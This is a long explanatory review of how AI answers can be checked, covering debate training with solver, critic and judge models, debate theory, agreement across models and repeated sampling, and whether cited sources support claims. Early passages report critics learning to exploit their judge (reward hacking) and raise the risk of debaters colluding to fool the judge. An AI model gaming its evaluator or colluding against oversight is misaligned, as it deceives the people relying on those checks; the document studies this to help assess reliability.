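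The judge fared worse in a smaller experiment with a similar design. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained one model as both solver and critic on competition mathematics.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash version | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
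| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or an untrained copy of the Qwen model |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens (several hundred words) |
| Runs | several for debate and RLAIF | one per set-up |
| Solver's accuracy | rose, then held | rose |
| Judge's reliability | held up much longer than without a critic | fell |

With the weaker judge, debate improved the solver more than training with a judge alone, but less than training with the correct answers. With the stronger judge, the methods gave similar results. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to exploit the judge, so the judge rejected a growing share of correct solutions.

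Wells and colleagues don't claim that the experiment shows which method is better. They ran each method only once, put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison, and lacked some of the controls they wanted.

They mainly blame two features of the design: the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, and it has the last word. Kenton and colleagues' main set-up also has both features, so these can't fully explain why the results differ. The limit on critique length is a more plausible explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' critics also overwhelmed the judge when they could write at length. But neither team varied this limit while keeping everything else the same.

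Kenton and colleagues favour another explanation. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and they had restricted its reasoning to make the task harder. It therefore had less mathematics left to learn, so exploiting the judge may have been relatively more rewarding.

The quality of the judge probably also matters. Wells and colleagues found that the stronger judge was exploited more slowly and less severely. In Wang's experiments, which had no critic, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up less badly fooled (rank correlation −0.69 across 12 combinations of models). Twelve combinations were too few to establish whether the judge's own ability matters more than the gap between it and the model being trained.

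It's also unclear whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, using an untrained critic worked no better than using none. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) approximated training by generating up to 20 drafts and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. They tested this on only ten programming questions. When the judge worked alone, more selection made the chosen programs less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting among the critic's drafts as well brought no significant further gain.

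A solver that learns to fool the judge reaches users in the finished product, but developers can discard a critic that does the same. Wells and colleagues therefore suggest that a badly behaved critic may be tolerable if the solver keeps improving. They could tell that the solver was improving because they had the correct answers. On legal or medical questions with no agreed answer, a developer would see only that the judge rejected most solutions, and might not know whether the solutions were getting better.

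### What the theory assumes

The theoretical case for debate also starts with a judge of limited ability. In the 2018 proof, the number of steps the judge can carry out grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length (polynomial time). A single adviser can help such a judge with any question in NP, the class of questions whose answers have short proofs to check. Two perfect debaters can help with any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger.

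For example, debate can help a judge decide whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The judge can't examine every possible game, so the debaters play a single game, each choosing the best move available, and the judge only has to look at the final position.

The proof assumes that the judge reads that final position correctly, so it does not cover a judge who prefers longer critiques. It also assumes that the debaters always find the best move. An honest debater's best move against a false argument is to point to the flawed step, and sometimes no one can find it.

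Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. The debater splits all the other possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and asserts that each range contains no divisor. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so at least one of the 1,000 assertions must be false. But the test doesn't show which one, and existing computers can't always find a divisor of a number that size. The dishonest debater may not know which assertion is false either.

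This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. The honest debater can only guess if the judge asks it to name the false step. In this example it could explain the quick test instead, but in many fields it might have no such shortcut, only good reason to think the conclusion is wrong. The judge then has no good rule, because accepting every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw lets false arguments win, while rejecting them all makes correct ones lose too.

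Jonah Brown-Cohen, a co-author of the Gemini experiment, and colleagues have proposed two responses. The first, from 2023, is doubly-efficient debate. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. The protocol assumes that the honest debater can carry out a step-by-step procedure for reaching the answer, and that the judge can reliably check any single step. The judge then has to examine only the step that the opponent challenges. The guarantee doesn't extend to questions for which nobody has a workable procedure.

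The second, from 2025, is prover-estimator debate, which deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick one of the smaller claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. A prover that doesn't know where its own argument fails will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

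Debate works only if correct answers have stable arguments, meaning small errors in the probabilities assigned to the steps don't change the conclusion. A long argument in which every step must hold can easily fail this condition. If 1,000 independent steps each have a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 37%. At 99.99% each, it is about 90%. Few estimators could tell 99.9% from 99.99% for a single step, but the conclusion depends on the difference.

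Both debaters must also try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that two systems with a shared aim could cooperate to fool the judge, and they hope to avoid this by starting with models that don't yet have such an aim and training them as opponents from then on.

The experiments are much simpler than either of these protocols. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Finding a flaw in the reasoning wasn't always enough, because flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. The judge might then have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

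### Whether released chatbots use debate training

Neither Google DeepMind publication names a released assistant that developers trained through debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton present the method as research and hope to extend it to tasks with no checkable answer, such as judging the quality of writing or open-ended research. They expect developers to use current models as judges when training the next generation, which would make reward hacking a more pressing problem. A user can't tell from an answer whether the model learned to give correct answers or to satisfy a judge, and should check it the same way in either case.

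## Asking several models and counting agreement

A user can ask a chatbot the same question again and see whether the answer changes, even without knowing how developers trained it. They can also ask models from different companies, or have several models discuss the question until they agree. These checks require no knowledge of the field, because the user only has to see whether the answers match. Unlike a critic, each model answers the question itself.

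Agreement between models is a useful check only if their wrong answers tend to differ. How much they differ depends on the models and the kind of question.

### Asking one model many times

A chatbot's words are usually chosen partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency is a method that collects several answers from one model and keeps the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which voting over 40 answers raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

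The right answer can win such a vote without a majority. If a model gets a sum right 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will win given enough samples. But if it's right 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a large vote will nearly always be wrong, and the user would do better to ask once. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems in its test. The level of agreement among a few samples did not indicate which problems those were.

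Counting votes is harder when the answers are sentences, because two sentences can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by counting meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Use another model to compare the answers, and group any two that each imply the other.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on.
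4. Calculate the entropy, which is higher when the answers are more spread out:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

Suppose someone asks a model ten times which article of a law sets out a requirement. If all ten answers name the same article, the entropy is 0. If five name one article, three name another and two name a third, it is 1.03 (using natural logarithms), and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A user can do a rough version of this by asking the question in a few new conversations and comparing the answers.

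A low semantic entropy score doesn't mean the answer is true. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only invented answers that change from one sample to the next. These are usually called confabulations, but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses that word for errors that recur however the user words the question. Repeated sampling misses errors that stay the same across samples. Rewording the question as well as repeating it should expose a few more errors, since some disappear when the wording changes.

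### Errors that stay the same

Stable errors can be very common on difficult questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 students on a graduate computing course who asked each question 50 times. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published shares, counting agreement of 80% or more as a pass.

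| Model | Majority answer right, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer right on those | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 1.2 |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, was the most consistent but no more accurate than the mini version. When at least 40 of its 50 answers agreed, the chance that the majority answer was right rose only from 48% to 52%. On 28% of the questions, it gave a consistent wrong answer to every student who tried, although on average only two or three students tried each question. Some of the consistency came from a bias toward options in certain positions, so anyone repeating a multiple-choice question should shuffle the options.

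The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions using known model versions, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the mini version but not more accurate.

These models date from 2025 and, unlike many newer ones, don't reason at length before answering. Such reasoning probably won't solve the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same models with and without reasoning and reports that reasoning concentrates their errors on fewer wrong answers, though it doesn't establish that this makes voting measurably less useful. Weighting votes by the model's confidence didn't significantly beat a plain majority in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) finds that the gains from extra samples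 level off early in newer models.

### How often different models make the same mistake

An obvious response is to ask a different company's model, in the hope that it has different weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' errors do differ, using more than 350 models, most of them now outdated. They took published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM (71 models) and one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models).

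For every pair of models, researchers looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

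Pairs of models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. Accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those factors. Faulty answer keys might explain some of this, because good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, so a user can't rely on brand names to tell which models are independent.

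Shared errors also mean that a long list of agreeing models contains less evidence than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *n* is the number of models and *r* the average correlation:

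equivalent number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ten judges with a correlation (*r*) of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 4.8, because the formula levels off at 1 ÷ *r*. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

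### What it means when two models agree

Suppose a user asks two models that each answer 85% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, the models will rarely give the same wrong answer.

Now suppose, for illustration, that the second model also errs on half of the questions the first one gets wrong. When both err, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, as on HELM. The table shows what would happen on 2,000 questions.

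| Result | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,445 | 1,550 |
| Both wrong, same option | 15 | 90 |
| Both wrong, different options | 30 | 60 |
| Only the first right | 255 | 150 |
| Only the second right | 255 | 150 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 1,445 of 1,460, about 99% | 1,550 of 1,640, about 94.5% |

If the models' errors are independent, agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 85% to about 99% (a likelihood ratio of 17), so an agreed answer is wrong about once in 97 times. If the models share errors, the chance rises to about 94.5% (a ratio of about 3), and an agreed answer is wrong about once in 18 times. Models with shared errors also agree more often, on 82% of questions instead of 73%, so frequent agreement doesn't show that the agreed answers are reliable.

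If the two models give different answers, the chance that the first is right drops from 85% to 47% with independent errors and 42% with shared ones. A user who has accepted the first model's answer should then stop relying on it and look for other evidence, because the disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

### A vote of fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique and colleagues took a majority vote of their 15 models on the 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes alone. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM, because it may describe the whole group of failing models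 rather than pairs.

The majority vote scored almost 10 points above the 15 models' average of 74.6%, and only the top four models beat it. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting "does not help" is therefore too strong. A vote would help someone who doesn't know which model is good at Colombian law, though someone who does know would do better to use the best model.

Unanimity was more informative but less common. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so when every model chose the same option, that option was right at least 95% of the time. On one of those five questions the correct option was "both", and on another it was "none". The models tended to choose a specific, plausible option instead. A third question depended on a document the models didn't have. If a question needs a missing document or rests on a false choice, asking more models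 is unlikely to reveal that.

Manrique and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini's than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. They take this as a sign that models of similar ability resemble each other regardless of who makes them. But their measure also counts agreement on correct answers, and any two accurate models will agree on most of those.

### A panel that did better

The strongest results in favour of asking several models come from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Liu, an independent researcher, had Alibaba's Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem. Three models from other companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once, without seeing those solutions or each other's work. The method selected the solution whose answer the most panel members had also reached.

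| Problems | Most common of the 12 answers | Qwen scores its own solutions | Panel agreement | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (30) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad mathematics (674) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA, graduate science (198) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge (1,000) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

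The panel beat self-consistency on all four benchmarks, although the difference on GPQA was not statistically significant. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 is only six problems. When Qwen and the panel members each gave one direct answer per problem, the voted answer was correct on 70.0% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 43.3% for a vote over 32 answers from Qwen alone.

Liu attributes the advantage to less correlated errors. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different companies. (The two-model example with shared errors has a correlation of 0.41, so its assumed figure is reasonable.) The explanation is plausible but not fully established, because when Liu compared panels of different models with repeated answers from equally accurate models, the panels did clearly better on AIME 2024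 but hardly any better on AIME 2025 or GPQA.

For a non-expert, a more useful result is what happened when all four models agreed. The likelihood ratios below follow from Liu's figures.

| Problems | Vote right, all problems | Unanimous | Right when unanimous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 95.6% | 85% | 99.5% | about 10 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53% | 92.5% | 4.5 |
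| GPQA | 36.9% | 13% | 76.9% | 5.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48% | 70.2% | 2.8 |

Liu attributes the weaker results on GPQA and MMLU-Pro to misconceptions that the models share. On GPQA, the low starting score of 36.9% seems to matter more. The likelihood ratio there would raise an 85% chance of being right to about 97%, though it is based on only 26 unanimous answers. The starting score is also oddly low for these models, and Liu doesn't say why.

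Six of those 26 answers counted as wrong. Two of them were correct but in a different format from the official answer. For another, all four models gave a chemical energy per mole (a standard amount of a substance), while the official answer gave it per gram. A strict marker would call that an error, but a mild one. The other three were real shared mistakes. In one, all four models counted a particle's orbits in the same way and got 2,500 instead of 3,536.

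Liu's results are compatible with the Colombian ones because Liu compares the panel with repeated answers from one model, whereas Manrique and colleagues compare the vote with the best model in a very uneven group. Liu also concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the others are much weaker. Given both results, a sensible approach is to use the best available model's answer and check it against the others to judge how much to trust it.

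Checking for agreement doesn't have to take many queries. Liu asked two models first and brought in two more only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this was as accurate as always asking four models and took an average of 2.2 queries per problem. On GPQA, the first two models disagreed on 70% of the problems, so this saved few queries.

### Which questions suit this check

Agreement is most informative when there are many possible wrong answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two models that make unrelated mistakes will seldom reach the same one. In Ding's data, self-agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on four-option science questions for every model. Agreement is also informative for programs. Liu ran each model's program on the same inputs, and when all the outputs matched, the program passed its official tests 95.2% of the time, compared with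 52.9% when the outputs differed. A user with a list of options could therefore leave them out and ask for the answer directly.

The answers also have to be easy to compare. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that when it's unclear whether two answers are equivalent, extra votes can produce a confident shared error. Two long replies about a tenancy dispute may agree on the general law but differ on whether the tenant has to pay. It helps to ask each model for a short conclusion, such as a date, an amount, or a yes or no, and compare those.

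Even when a question has many possible wrong answers, models can all give the same one if they share a source of error. For example, they will probably all cite a repealed law if the new law is too recent to appear in any of their training text. Rephrasing the question or switching to another company's model won't help in that case.

Agreement between models is an even weaker sign of correctness on questions of interpretation. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 transcripts of 100 moments when a pupil had gone wrong in a mathematics lesson. The task was to identify why, or to answer that the transcript didn't contain enough information. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of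 models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the labels that two human raters had settled on. A majority vote of the models scored 0.57 against those labels, no better than the best single model.

The models diagnosed misunderstood concepts too readily. In one transcript, the recording cut out before the pupil finished answering. The human raters said it was impossible to tell what had gone wrong, but all three models diagnosed a gap in the pupil's understanding. The human labels are also open to question, since the raters' kappa was only 0.59 before they discussed their differences, and Cohn and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult cases. Even so, a parent who asked three chatbots about a child's homework could easily get the same unjustified diagnosis from all of them, and the same might happen with questions about a symptom or a colleague's behaviour.

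### Forecasts

Models also often agree when predicting future events, but some of that agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already resolved. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

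The correlation alone can't support that conclusion. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The outcome is the same for every model, which pushes the correlation up. If half the events happened, two people who picked numbers at random between 40% and 60% would have errors with a correlation of about 0.99, even though they shared no knowledge or bias. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared fault, and averaging their forecasts would not remove the overestimate.

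*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) averaged forecasts from 15 models on 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after all the models had been trained. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A formula that weighted each model based on 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others', and it gave nine models negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. A user with one question and no record of past answers can't work out such weights, and even with them the result was only slightly better than always saying 50%.

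### Letting the models discuss it

In multi-agent discussion, several models answer a question, read each other's answers, and revise their own over a few rounds. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed an early version in 2023. Researchers usually call this "multi-agent debate", although the models aren't assigned sides and there is no separate judge. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes the process as ending when the models agree or when a majority vote decides the answer.

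Discussion could catch an error that a vote would miss, if one model points out a flaw and the others recognise it. But discussion often ends in a vote, so any improvement over a single model might come from the vote alone. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects by comparing discussion with an immediate vote on the models' first answers. They tested five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, using three forms of discussion that lasted two, three or five rounds.

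| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Immediate vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst form of discussion | 65.5% | 56.7% |

For both models, the immediate vote was more accurate on average than any of the nine versions of discussion. Extra rounds of discussion tended to lower accuracy. On arithmetic, a single copy of one Qwen model was right 81% of the time and an immediate vote among copies was right 99% of the time, but after five rounds in which every copy saw all the others' answers, the group's accuracy was 67%. These were small models from 2024, though Choi and colleagues report that voting also explained most of the gain for a larger Qwen model.

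They also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose each model gives a weight of 6 to the right answer and 4 to a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then sees five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. On average three of the five are right, so the weights become 9 and 6, and the chance of a right answer is still 60%. Individual groups drift towards the right answer or the wrong one, but the average doesn't change. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.) An immediate vote does better because it combines five separate attempts before the models have influenced each other.

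The proof assumes that models count each other's answers and ignore the reasons, so it leaves open whether a good argument would help. It also predicts no change on average, whereas the arithmetic results suggest that discussion made answers worse. But Choi and colleagues got better results when they changed the procedure to help models keep correct answers.

Discussion also makes agreement harder to interpret. Once the models have read each other's answers, a user can't tell whether they reached the same conclusion separately or some changed their answers to match the others, as the minority often did in the panels that had to reach agreement on a debate. It's better to ask each model in a separate conversation and compare the answers before showing any model another's reply.

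## Checking an answer against its sources

Several models can repeat the same mistake, so users also need to check the evidence. Many chatbots now search the web and attach links to their answers, but a cited source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support the claim and be wrong.

### What a citation can settle

The easiest thing to check is whether a source exists. Most academic articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the article's page. A user should check that the code works and that the title on the page matches the one in the answer, because a real code may belong to an unrelated article. Software can do both, and can also look up the publication date and whether the journal has retracted the article. It can also search a document for a quotation, as the researchers' program did in the debates about stories. These questions have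 exact answers, so there's no reason to give them to a language model, which might get them wrong.

Checking that a cited source exists is the least informative check. In the Colombian test, confirming that a cited law existed raised the chance that the citation was correct from 53% to only 54%.

Someone has to read a source to find out whether it supports the claim. A non-expert can usually manage this when the claim is a date, an amount or a name. It's harder when the source and the answer differ by a single word. For example, a medical article might report that people who took a drug had fewer heart attacks, while the answer says the drug prevented them.

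Judging whether the source is right, and whether other good sources agree with it, usually takes some knowledge of the field. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used the claim that a windmill "could spin until it falls apart" without generating as much energy as was spent building it. The claim resembles a meme that quotes a Canadian professor, Thomas Homer-Dixon. The meme gets part of the quotation right but leaves out his point that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. A reader who searched for the quoted words might well find them, and would still end up with a false idea of wind power.

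### How often citations support the claim

Recent audits have found that models invent few sources but cite many that support only part of the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave unsolved biomedical questions to three models acting as research agents, which ran their own searches before answering. Almost all the sources they cited existed, though GLM-5.1 invented some, mostly clinical trial registration numbers. A grading model then compared each real source with the claim it was cited for.

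| Model | Real citations | Supported the claim | Partly supported it | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

The overall share of wrong papers was 10.6% when a second model did the grading, so the figure depends on the grader. The audit found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and how well the evidence supported the rest of the answer, so users can't assume that an answer that looks careful cites the right papers.

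Results for general-purpose assistants vary widely. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 audit of seven models by Wu and colleagues, in which 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. These figures are compatible because a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported. If 30% of statements were unsupported and the errors were independent, a response with five statements would have an 83% chance of containing at least one error.

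Newer research agents seem to do better, at least on some tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research were accurate, and 94% of those from Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, a test based on 100 real tasks from users of the search company Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. DRACO's marking schemes deduct the most for errors in medicine and law, where non-experts often need help.

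Searching longer doesn't necessarily make an agent's answer more reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) separately measured whether an agent's links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant, and whether the claims matched the pages. When agents searched more, their claims matched the pages less often, probably because they had more material than they could handle, while the other two measures stayed about the same. A user who only checks that a few links lead to relevant pages would therefore miss these errors.

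A model can read a page, cite it and still get it wrong, because writing a statement and attaching a citation are partly separate processes. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a 2026 experiment by van Dort and Heuss on a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

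*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that many claims have support in pages that the assistant found but never cited. In ChatGPT's answers, claims had an average factuality score of 3.47 when the citation beside them supported them, 3.35 when another cited page did, and 3.33 when an uncited search result did. Claims with no support in any of these pages were less factual. So if a link doesn't support a claim, the user should look for another source before rejecting the claim, and become more suspicious if there isn't one.

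### Reading the evidence or reading an explanation

Reading sources takes time, and a model can explain what they contain instead. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches using GPT-3.5, so its figures describe an older model. Eighty online workers each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims were difficult because other people had written them from Wikipedia articles to fool readers.

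The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claim, and the others received ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation with a verdict, both, or one explanation for each side. GPT-3.5 wrote all the explanations from the same passages, and its verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
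|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| An explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people who read an explanation were right 74% of the time and took about one minute, while people who read passages were right 73% of the time and took two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers did worse than people who saw only the claim. About 41% of those who rejected a wrong explanation had noticed that it contradicted itself.

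Adding the passages to the explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 43% when GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Si and colleagues conclude that showing both had no advantage over showing passages alone. That conclusion may be too strong. The group that saw both had an overall accuracy of about 77% if the figures in the table are weighted by how often GPT-3.5 was right, and groups of 16 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

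Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links instead of passages. They showed 308 American adults eight yes-or-no style questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Participants didn't know that half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, some with three links found by Perplexity, some with both and some with neither. The links were real and mostly led to accurate information. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the published figures.

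| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| With explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Explanations made participants accept more answers, both right and wrong, while links helped them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Even with links, a participant's acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was right. This was partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right unaided, so participants found the wrong answers more plausible from the start.

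Another reason is that most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When people did click, they accepted 81.7% of the right answers and 63.0% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.3. The ratio was 0.99 when nobody clicked. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers even though better information was one click away.

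Self-contradiction was one useful clue in the explanations. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Anyone can check an explanation for contradictions, but most explanations for wrong answers contained none.

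### When the evidence is on the same screen

Warren and colleagues recruited 208 English speakers through Prolific and showed each of them eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. For each claim, the small open model Qwen2.5-14B gave a verdict of true or false and a certainty percentage. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page. They had up to five minutes per claim to choose between using the model's verdict and doing more research.

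In a pilot, the researchers asked people whether the claim was true. People read the documents and paid little attention to the model, so the researchers changed the question to one about relying on the model.

One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, including which passages conflicted, and a control group saw only the verdict and percentage. The researchers chose the eight claims so that the model was wrong on four of them.

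| Group | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.9 |
| Uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.2 |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.1 |
| All participants | 73.4% | 35.7% | 2.1 |

The differences between groups were not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance, but found no sign that they reduced it more than the other kinds of explanation did. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations confusing, understandably, since the windmill one listed the same passage as both increasing and reducing the model's certainty.

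People made good decisions about 69% of the time, where a good decision meant using a right verdict or not using a wrong one. This measure differs slightly from accuracy, because someone who chose more research hadn't necessarily concluded that the verdict was wrong. The displayed certainty also influenced people. They used 63% of verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 47% of the others, although the researchers had balanced certainty and correctness so that the number didn't indicate whether a verdict was right.

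About 64% of the 208 participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In the control group 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups given explanations, so the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence allowed people to evaluate the model's output successfully. That is plausible, but every group had access to it, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the published version of the experiment, provides a partial comparison. Participants used the model's verdict in 50% of decisions where they reported relying on evidence and 64% of the others.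 This could mean that the evidence helped people spot errors, or that sceptical people read more of the evidence and accept fewer verdicts. Separate figures for right and wrong verdicts would help to settle this, but the comparison combines them.

The reported results on trust are also hard to interpret. Overall, participants who trusted the model more used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43), but the correlation is negative within each of the three groups. The groups had nearly the same average trust and use of verdicts, so these figures can't all be correct.

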